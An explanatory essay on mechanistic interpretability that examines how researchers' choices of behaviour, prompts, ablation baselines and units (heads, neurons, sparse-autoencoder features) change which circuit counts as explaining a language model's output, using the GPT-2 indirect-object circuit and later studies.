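# How the choice of system boundary determines what counts as an explanation in model interpretability

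## Networks, circuits and the decisions that set a boundary

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". We could explain this by pointing to English grammar or to the text the model learned from. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, instead search inside the model for the parts whose activity produces "Mary" and try to work out what each part does. They first have to decide what to look at, and what they find depends partly on that decision.

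### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. The model's activations are the numbers it computes between the prompt and the logits. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

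GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with 12 layers. At each token position it carries along a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer adds to that vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

The attention term is the sum of 12 attention heads, the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to those with large weights) and adds a transformed mix of the information at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms each position separately. Because layers only add, a researcher can ask how much each head or block contributed to the final score for "Mary".

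One can also draw the whole computation as a graph, with the parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this graph as causal, so anything between prompt and output is a candidate cause, whether it is an entire layer, a head, a neuron (a single number in an activation vector), or a direction across many neurons. Directions matter because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the model represents, such as "this name has occurred before", and they often identify it with such a direction.

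To find out which nodes matter, researchers interfere with them. In an ablation they replace a node's activation with a fixed or unrelated value. In activation patching they copy the activation over from a run on a different prompt. The effect of a set of nodes $S$ on prompt $x$ is then

$$m(x) - m(x;\, S \leftarrow \tilde{h}),$$

where $m$ is some measure of the output and $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement value. The researcher has to supply every symbol in that expression. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that, according to the researcher, produces the behaviour in question.

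### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates, filled them with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A model could solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out that procedure.

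| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and produce the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the last token, pick up that signal and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
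| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names as well, but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Replace the Name Movers when a researcher ablates them |

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output. It first replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with what the same head computes on a sentence with three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped sharply for three heads, which the paper called Name Movers. A check of their outputs showed that they copy the name they attend to in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The paper then searched for heads that change where the Name Movers attend, found the four S-Inhibition heads, and traced back another step in the same way. Unexpectedly, ablating all three Name Movers reduced the logit difference by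 only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over the copying. Why they do so remained unclear.

To test a circuit, researchers run it alone. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences and letting the rest of the model run. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference of the circuit run this way and $F(M)$ that of the full model. The circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's score.

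A circuit can pass that test and still miss half the mechanism. If a model contains two copies of the same machinery and either one suffices, a circuit containing only one copy gets a perfect score. The completeness criterion guards against this by requiring that removing any subset $K$ from the circuit have a similar result to removing it from the full model, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should stay small for every $K$. There are too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for subsets with large gaps found some of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, as the researchers who found it acknowledge. The subsets with large gaps mix heads from several classes in ways that they could not interpret.

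Minimality instead tests whether the circuit contains nodes it doesn't need. For each node $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that, once $K$ has been removed, also removing $v$ clearly changes $F$. Every head passed, though for some the difference was little more than 1% of the original score.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few with unclear attention patterns. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. Tests on random subsets of heads quickly showed that it was less complete, but faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

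GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but the four-year-old circuit is still a common test bed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the task, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the heads' roles as settled and builds new experiments on them.

### Five decisions

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the steps that studies like this one follow. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it. They then divide the model into a graph of units and patch away whatever the behaviour does not need. Their algorithm automates only the patching, as does the more recent search agent in *MechRL* (2026), so people still make the other choices. *MechRL* treats the behaviour and units as choices to make once per behaviour, whereas Conmy and colleagues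 describe researchers going back to change the prompts or units until the explanation satisfies them.

The boundary of an analysis is the set of decisions about what to include and how to treat the rest. The "Mary" example involves five decisions: which behaviour and inputs to study, what to count as a unit, which units to keep, how to treat the other units, and where to set the outer edge.

Wang and colleagues explain a narrower behaviour than "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects". In all their main prompts, the giver's name occurs twice and the receiver's once. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names repeat, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%, and the S-Inhibition heads attended to positions that the original analysis had not covered. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*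 (2024) repeats "Mary" three times; if the model dropped whichever name occurs most often, it should now answer "John". The choice of measure also narrows the behaviour. The model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time when only the two names are compared, but the average probability of the right name among all possible tokens is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the task, which leaves a fair number of failures to explain, whereas the two-name comparison leaves hardly any.

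The boundary also depends on the choice of units. Wang and colleagues use attention heads, split up by token position. Conmy and colleagues mention coarser and finer options, from whole attention heads and MLP blocks down to individual neurons. This choice affects how large the circuit appears. It includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) redoes the analysis with features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for the purpose, extracts from the activations. Most of the resulting parts match the known classes of heads. One part fits less neatly, because when the sentence opens "When John and Mary", the Name Movers locate "Mary" through a feature that marks a name following "and", and that route cannot work when the sentence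 opens "When Mary and John". A description in terms of heads, averaged over both orders, makes the two cases look like a single mechanism.

Where to stop adding units is partly a matter of taste. The backup class has eight members because Wang and colleagues kept heads with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, though they add that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt the list. It checks, prompt by prompt, whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model. The two agree on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Restoring 63 of the omitted combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage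 points. Errors are rare here, 225 in 26,000 prompts, so they barely affect an average score. The 26 heads may be enough for someone who wants to know how the model succeeds, but debugging its mistakes requires a different list.

The parts of the model outside the circuit still need some activation value. Wang and colleagues used averages over three-name sentences, which remove the information that a name repeats but preserve the grammar. Averages over the original prompts would have kept that information, and setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average. Because the chosen averages preserve the grammar, the circuit explains why the model says "Mary" instead of "John" but not why it produces a name at all. The choice of values also affects the circuit's faithfulness score, which is measured on a scale where the full model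 gets 1. Zhang and colleagues give the same 26 heads a score of 0.956 when they fill in averages and 0.644 when they fill in activations from individual three-name prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that other reasonable ways of running the test move the original 87% above 100% or below zero.

Wang and colleagues leave the MLP blocks running but do not explain them. Knocking out any single block after the first does little harm, but knocking out all of them together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model prefers the wrong name. The 26 heads therefore rely on parts that the explanation does not describe. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a strict usage in which only a complete causal path from input to output counts as a mechanistic explanation. Whether this circuit meets that standard is debatable.

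Finally, the analysis here ends at the logits for one next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, notes that most circuit methods stop there. This leaves out the procedure that picks a token from the logits, and would also leave out the memory and tools of a chatbot built around the model. The omission matters little for explaining "Mary", but it would matter more if an assistant had looked the name up.

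### Detail and audience

The boundary is distinct from the level of detail, though the two are easily confused. "Drop the repeated name and output the other" and a list of 26 heads with their attention patterns describe the same circuit, and the 87% applies to both. Some shortening is unavoidable because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe observe, a complete causal account of a complicated system would be too burdensome to be useful. The choice of units affects both boundary and detail, since nobody can give a neuron-by-neuron account after measuring only heads. But redescribing a circuit without changing any intervention or measurement changes only the detail. Omitting the backup heads from a summary is a change of this kind, whereas omitting them from the circuit replaces their activity with averages and can change the scores.

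Barez and colleagues also treat human interpretability as its own dimension of evaluation, separate from faithfulness and completeness. They suggest measuring it by whether people predict the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it. A circuit could reproduce the model closely and still baffle everyone who reads about it. Barez and colleagues worry more about explanations that readers find persuasive but that have little to do with what the network computes.

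The figures for GPT-2 small suggest that an explanation can change a good deal when a researcher moves one part of the boundary and leaves the model alone. If this holds more widely, is "the indirect-object circuit" something in the model, or is it there only relative to a certain set of prompts, units and averages? Either way, what entitles a researcher to draw the boundary in one place and not another?

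## Choosing the behaviour, the inputs and the baseline

The question of why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" is incomplete until someone names an alternative, such as "John", or "the" followed by a description of a person. In the 1970s, philosophers of science noticed that everyday why-questions are incomplete in the same way, and their account applies to circuit experiments with little change.

### Why this and not that

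In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who asks this may want to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he chose the apple over other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the last question but a bad explanation of why he chose the apple over other fruit. Van Fraassen so writes the general form as "Why P in contrast to the other members of X?", where X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives that speakers usually leave unstated. He credits the idea to Alan Garfinkel, Jon Dorling and, before them, unpublished work by Bengt Hansson.

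Changing the contrast can remove the explanation. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, a late complication of syphilis. He has it because he had untreated syphilis. But suppose every member of his country club has also had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why only he developed paresis. Van Fraassen says this question has no answer, even though the facts about the son are the same.

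The contrast also determines what to hold fixed. In an example van Fraassen takes from Norwood Russell Hanson, a carriage-builder blames a fatal crash on faulty brakes, and a city planner blames it on tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the brakes as given and points out that the driver could have avoided the crash with a clear view. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given. Each varies what the other holds fixed, so we can't simply merge the two answers. On van Fraassen's account, context selects only among factors that are already scientifically relevant, so explanation isn't arbitrary.

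*Explanation's Many Contrasts* (Leiden University) reports that philosophers now commonly accept that most or all explanations involve contrasts. They disagree somewhat about what follows. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) argues that the contrastive reading can and should be equivalent to the older reading, on which "Why P?" asks about the single proposition P. Even if that is right, the person asking has to state the alternative somewhere, if only inside the proposition.

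It is harder to say what makes an answer favour P over its rivals. Hansson proposed that the answer should make P more probable than the average member of the contrast class. Van Fraassen objected that taking vitamin C would then explain recovery from a cold even if it had no effect, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers. An experimenter could catch the mistake by withholding vitamin C and finding that just as many people recover. Ablating a unit that has no effect on the behaviour is roughly the same test.

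In activation patching, the researcher sets the contrast by choosing a clean prompt that produces the target behaviour and an altered prompt that differs from it in some respect. The researcher then replaces activations from the clean prompt with those from the altered one. A unit with the same activation on both prompts shows no effect, however much it contributes to the output. In the "Mary" example, the altered prompt could have Mary as the giver instead of John. Both prompts then call for a name, so the experiment can only find units that help select one name over the other.

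The direction of patching also matters, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains. A researcher can run the clean prompt and patch altered activations into everything outside the circuit, or run the altered prompt and patch clean activations into the circuit. Both procedures check whether the output matches the full model's. But in the second, information from the clean prompt can flow out of the circuit through connections that the circuit omits, so the output may match partly because of those connections.

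### A model with three parts

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much can depend on the baseline. It receives an input $x$, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and has three parts:

$$h_1 = 2x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = 3.$$

It adds them up and outputs "yes" if the sum is above 4.2. The sum is 6 when $x = 1$ and 3 when $x = 0$, so the model outputs "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. A set of parts is sufficient if the model still gives the same answer to each input when only those parts work normally and the others take their baseline values. The aim is to find the smallest sufficient circuits, meaning those that stop being sufficient if they lose any part.

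With zero as the baseline, $h_1$ alone gives sums of 2 and 0, so the model never outputs "yes". Adding $h_3$ raises the sums to 5 and 3, which fall on the correct sides of 4.2. No other pair works, because $h_2$ with $h_3$ reaches only 4, and $h_1$ with $h_2$ reaches only 3. The unique smallest sufficient circuit is therefore $\{h_1, h_3\}$.

Now suppose the omitted parts are set to their means, which are 1, 0.5 and 3. Part $h_1$ is enough by itself, with sums of $2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5$ and $0 + 0.5 + 3 = 3.5$. Part $h_2$ is also enough by itself, with sums of 5 and 4. Patching in values from the opposite input gives a third result, where $h_1$ is enough and $h_2$ is not. The table lists the sums for $x = 1$ and then $x = 0$, in bold where the model's answers stay the same.

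| Parts kept | Baseline: zero | Baseline: mean | Baseline: opposite input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 | 3, 6 |
| $h_1$ | 2, 0 | **5.5, 3.5** | **5, 4** |
| $h_2$ | 1, 0 | **5, 4** | 4, 5 |
| $h_3$ | 3, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 | 3, 6 |
| $h_1, h_2$ | 3, 0 | **6, 3** | **6, 3** |
| $h_1, h_3$ | **5, 3** | **5.5, 3.5** | **5, 4** |
| $h_2, h_3$ | 4, 3 | **5, 4** | 4, 5 |

Nothing about the model differs between the columns. Part $h_3$ always supplies 3, and without it the sum would never exceed 4.2. Zero ablation takes that contribution away, so $h_3$ belongs to the explanation. The mean of a constant is the constant itself, so mean ablation leaves the contribution in place and $h_3$ drops out. The first baseline suits someone asking why the model ever outputs "yes", and the second suits someone asking why it does so for 1 rather than 0. (That two circuits pass under the mean baseline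 is a separate difficulty, since rival circuits can remain after every choice has been made.)

Any threshold from 4 up to, but not including, 5 gives the same smallest circuits, but the example does depend on the measure. If the researcher recorded the gap between the two sums instead of the answers, $h_3$ would make no difference even under zero ablation, because $h_1$ alone and $h_1$ with $h_3$ both give a gap of 2.

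*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes a real counterpart of $h_3$ in a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program instead of training, so that they would know its algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to the attention head that computes this proportion, matters only because it gives the head each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so patching in activations from another input preserves this information and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the activations with zeros removes the information, which makes the connection indispensable.

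Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods based on patching from other inputs. They counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, and all three methods appeared to make mistakes. The 2024 paper applied the methods to individual connections and scored them against a correct circuit that matched the baseline. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. The paper concludes that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit.

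### How the method moved published scores

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained model, so researchers have to rely on faithfulness scores. In 2024 *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way. Among other things, the tests differed in the size of the units, the baseline, whether they ablated units or connections, and whether they treated token positions separately.

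The paper then retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported to preserve 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. When the test kept token positions separate, the median score was well above 100%. This is awkward because that version of the test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and so did patching from individual three-name prompts instead of averaging over them. Scores rose with the number of prompts averaged and were higher when the giver's name came first in the sentence.

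The score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took a percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. A few prompts score tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logits for the two names are nearly equal and the denominator is therefore close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points.

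The paper recommends testing a circuit at the level at which the researcher claims it, so a circuit described as a list of connections should be tested on connections. Most of the other choices have no single correct method, according to the paper. Its experiments on trained models rescore circuits that others had already found, so they don't show how much a circuit would change if researchers searched for it with different inputs.

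### Rare words and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each word occurs in it. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractor words, and then the first five again, and the model should respond with the sixth. Because the words are random, their meaning doesn't help and the task is pure copying.

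The study divided words into four frequency bands with matching word lengths and added a control condition that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. For each model and condition, the researchers generated three sets of prompts and ran ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, on each set, producing 75 circuits in total. The altered prompts replaced the repeated five words with random words from the same band, which removed the pattern for the model to copy.

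Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, though only by 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. In the largest model, the rarest band needed 3.2% of all connections and the most common band 2.5%. Someone with only one circuit per band could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

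But the circuits mostly work on each other's words. On average, a circuit was only 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate on its own condition than on the others. The gap was larger in one direction, though. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% on more common ones, while circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

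They then tested whether the connections specific to a band help that band more than the others. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one band, and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others. The gain on the other bands was 81% of the gain on the band itself in the smallest model and 97% in the largest.

These figures don't seem to fit the paper's definition of band-specific connections as those found in one condition only. In all five models, the gain in a band's own condition equals, to two decimals, the entire gap between the common connections and the full circuit. That suggests the test added everything in the band's circuit beyond the common connections, including connections that several bands share. If so, high transfer is less surprising and is weaker evidence about the connections unique to a band.

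The result for the shared core does not have this problem. Connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of that gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The stricter core, limited to connections found in all five conditions, retains 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. It contains most of the heads that carry out the known copying procedure, in which some heads record the word before each position and others use that record to find the word to copy.

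Repeating the search on new prompts from the same band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet a circuit found on one set of prompts performed as well on another set as on its own. Much of the apparent specialisation therefore seems to be variation in which connections the algorithm happens to keep.

A test that could not detect specialisation would give the same reassuring result, so the researchers built a case where they knew specialisation existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. The circuit searches found an overlap of 0.211 between the two rules,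 compared with 0.789 between repeated searches for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

The study also measured how accuracy changes when the test leaves more connections active. Most circuit studies keep all the outgoing connections of any unit in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. Testing the strict core this way raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97% for the same list of connections. The core is incomplete by design, so these figures do not show how far a typical published circuit would fall under the strict test. They do show that a circuit can lack most of the connections it needs and still score almost perfectly on the looser test.

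The choice of baseline also matters here. When activations were patched in from altered prompts, a band's own connections helped that band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than they helped the others, a small but statistically reliable advantage. The advantage disappeared when activations were replaced with zeros, and Bayat Makou and colleagues take this as a sign that patching had created it. The evidence for that is thin, because zero ablation reduced the larger models to almost no accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to show. When activations were replaced with averages, the advantage was not statistically significant, but the estimates for the three largest models were larger than with patching, at 5 to 7 points.

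Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a difference in structure does not by itself establish a difference in mechanism, and that researchers should not treat a single discovered circuit as the only one. They recommend testing each circuit on every condition, keeping only the selected connections, and repeating the search. A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, again transferred well between bands. However, the rare-word circuits were no longer larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

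The researchers did not test whether bands differ in the token positions they use or in the features inside a head. ACDC keeps or drops a connection at all positions at once, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions and the transfer test would not detect it. The work also covers only one family of models and only prompts without worked examples. Frequency does have some effect on processing. In all five models, for reasons the researchers don't know, the prediction settled later for rare words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61–72%).

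### Pooling examples that work differently

Two different circuits may thus be the same mechanism, and one circuit can also cover two mechanisms. Common search methods score each connection on each prompt, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. If half the prompts depend on one set of connections and half on another, both sets can end up in the same circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced this situation in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They mixed addition problems with a task called entity binding, in which the prompt might put a key in one box and a rose in another, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They then searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of connections, and measured its faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and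 0 matches the model with every component ablated.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found on one task fail on the other, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its connections, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is largely the two single-task circuits combined, which a good faithfulness score does not reveal. In van Fraassen's terms, pooling the prompts treats two why-questions as if they were one.

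A single task label can hide similar variety, which is easier to miss than the difference between addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. Even a change in the queried item's position in a list can reduce a circuit's faithfulness. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on prompts that query the first item has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that query the eighth.

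The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way failure is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only partly overlap. Every circuit keeps the same share of connections, so the one-way failures cannot be due to circuit size, which is how Bayat Makou and colleagues explain the asymmetry in their own results.

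The two studies agree that transfer is the test that matters, and their overlap figures support this. The seven pairs that fail to transfer in either direction have a median overlap of 0.45, whereas circuits from different frequency bands in the largest Pythia model mostly transfer despite an overlap of only 0.37. The comparison is rough because the models and search methods differ, but overlap alone would rank these cases in the wrong order. The findings are compatible because changing how common the words are leaves the copying task intact, while adding a third person to a sentence or moving the queried item may require the model to do something else.

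Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method estimates how much each connection matters on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar estimates, and finds one circuit per cluster. On mixed tasks in GPT-2 small, it formed seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from one task's clusters scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other task. Randomly chosen groups of prompts produced circuits that worked on both tasks, as pooling the prompts does.

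Within a single task, the gains are smaller. For the seven pairs that fail in both directions, the method always put the two variants in different clusters. The resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts in four of the seven, whereas random groups showed a boundary in two. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be checked by testing each circuit on the other groups.

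The researchers hope this will lead to circuits whose boundaries come from the model's own computation instead of a task label. For now, the sorting still involves choices. It relies on estimates of what each connection contributes, and in the single-task experiments the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had written. Someone also has to read the prompts in each cluster and work out what behaviour they share.

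## Choosing the units: heads, neurons or learned features

After fixing the behaviour, the prompts and the baseline, a researcher still has to decide what kind of part a circuit may contain. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google with 26 layers, offers these candidates:

| Unit | Number in the model | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 26 | How far through the model some information has got | Which part of the layer supplied it |
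| Attention head or MLP block | 234 | Movement of information between positions, and processing at each position | Different jobs done inside the same head or block |
| MLP neuron | 239,616 | Differences inside an MLP block | Properties spread over many neurons, and the work of attention heads |
| Direction | Unlimited | A property spread over many neurons | Any indication of which directions to examine |
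| Learned feature | 425,984 in one public set | A finite list of directions, found without labelled examples | Whatever the list fails to capture |

Heads, blocks and neurons are parts of the model itself, whereas learned features come from a second network that researchers must train. Mueller and colleagues look for units that give explanations that use few parts (sparse), cover many inputs (general), apply to little besides the behaviour in question (selective) and stay true to the model (faithful). These aims can conflict. For example, treating the whole model as a single unit would cover every input but reveal nothing about any one behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also note that researchers seldom measure selectivity because they assume that a small, faithful circuit will be selective.

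### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have neurons, so that features have to share. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

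The first neuron changes with all three features and the second with $b$ and $c$, so neither neuron has a single meaning. Later layers can still separate the features. If only $a$ is present, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1 for $a$ and −0.5 for each of the others. If two features are present, each scores 0.5 and the absent one scores −1. If all three are present, they cancel and every score is zero. The arrangement works as long as few features occur together.

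If models do store features this way, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons, and a sparse autoencoder is a method for finding them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activation vector $x$ with a dictionary of directions, usually many more than $x$ has dimensions. It first computes a strength for each feature, then adds up the directions in proportion to those strengths:

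$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zeros, so that most features are off for any given token. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

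The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs fix the number of active features instead. The remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce.

After training, researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. The method's main attraction is that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Mueller and colleagues say that well-trained features are typically easier to interpret than neurons, though they doubt that anyone can yet measure this reliably. Neither term of the loss rewards a feature for making sense to people or for matching anything the model uses.

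### The same procedure at two levels

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how much the choice of unit matters. They used the same procedure to search for circuits made of components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They studied five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with at most 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

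For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much patching each unit from an altered prompt would change the model's answer, and kept the top 10% of units. Patching units one by one would have taken too long, so they used two approximations, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to that unit, averaged over several points between the two prompts. RelP also multiplies the change by a sensitivity, but calculates it by different rules.

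This gives a small circuit $C_i$ for each prompt $i$. The circuit for the task, $S$, contains the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\mathrm{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If the selected units varied at random from prompt to prompt, almost none would appear half the time and reuse would be close to zero.

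High reuse does not mean that a circuit belongs to one task in particular. To check this, Li and Subramani ablated each circuit by setting its units to zero and measured accuracy on fresh prompts from every task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points that the model loses on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap of task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

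A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit does as much harm as ablating the task's own.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Whether these models seem to have a circuit for addition depends on the choice of units, even when the models, prompts and search methods are the same. Someone who studied only components would find a stable list of parts that recurs from one sum to the next. But the list would serve almost as well for science questions, so the natural conclusion is that addition has no circuit of its own. Someone who studied only neurons would conclude that it does, because ablating the addition neurons harms addition far more than ablating another task's neurons. Those neurons make up only a small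 part of what matters on any one prompt, however, so they hardly describe how the model adds in general.

The choice of baseline changed several results in earlier experiments but makes little difference here. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, the EAP-IG gaps were 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

Part of the component result follows from how few components there are. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% is 24 components, and nearly all of those EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two lists of 24 blocks must share at least 22, whatever the tasks. Ablating so many blocks may also do so much damage that it no longer matters which task the list came from. Circuits in the Llama and Qwen models can differ more, because at least half of their components are heads, yet their gaps are still only −0.6 to 2.7 points.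 But these circuits also contain most of the model's MLP blocks.

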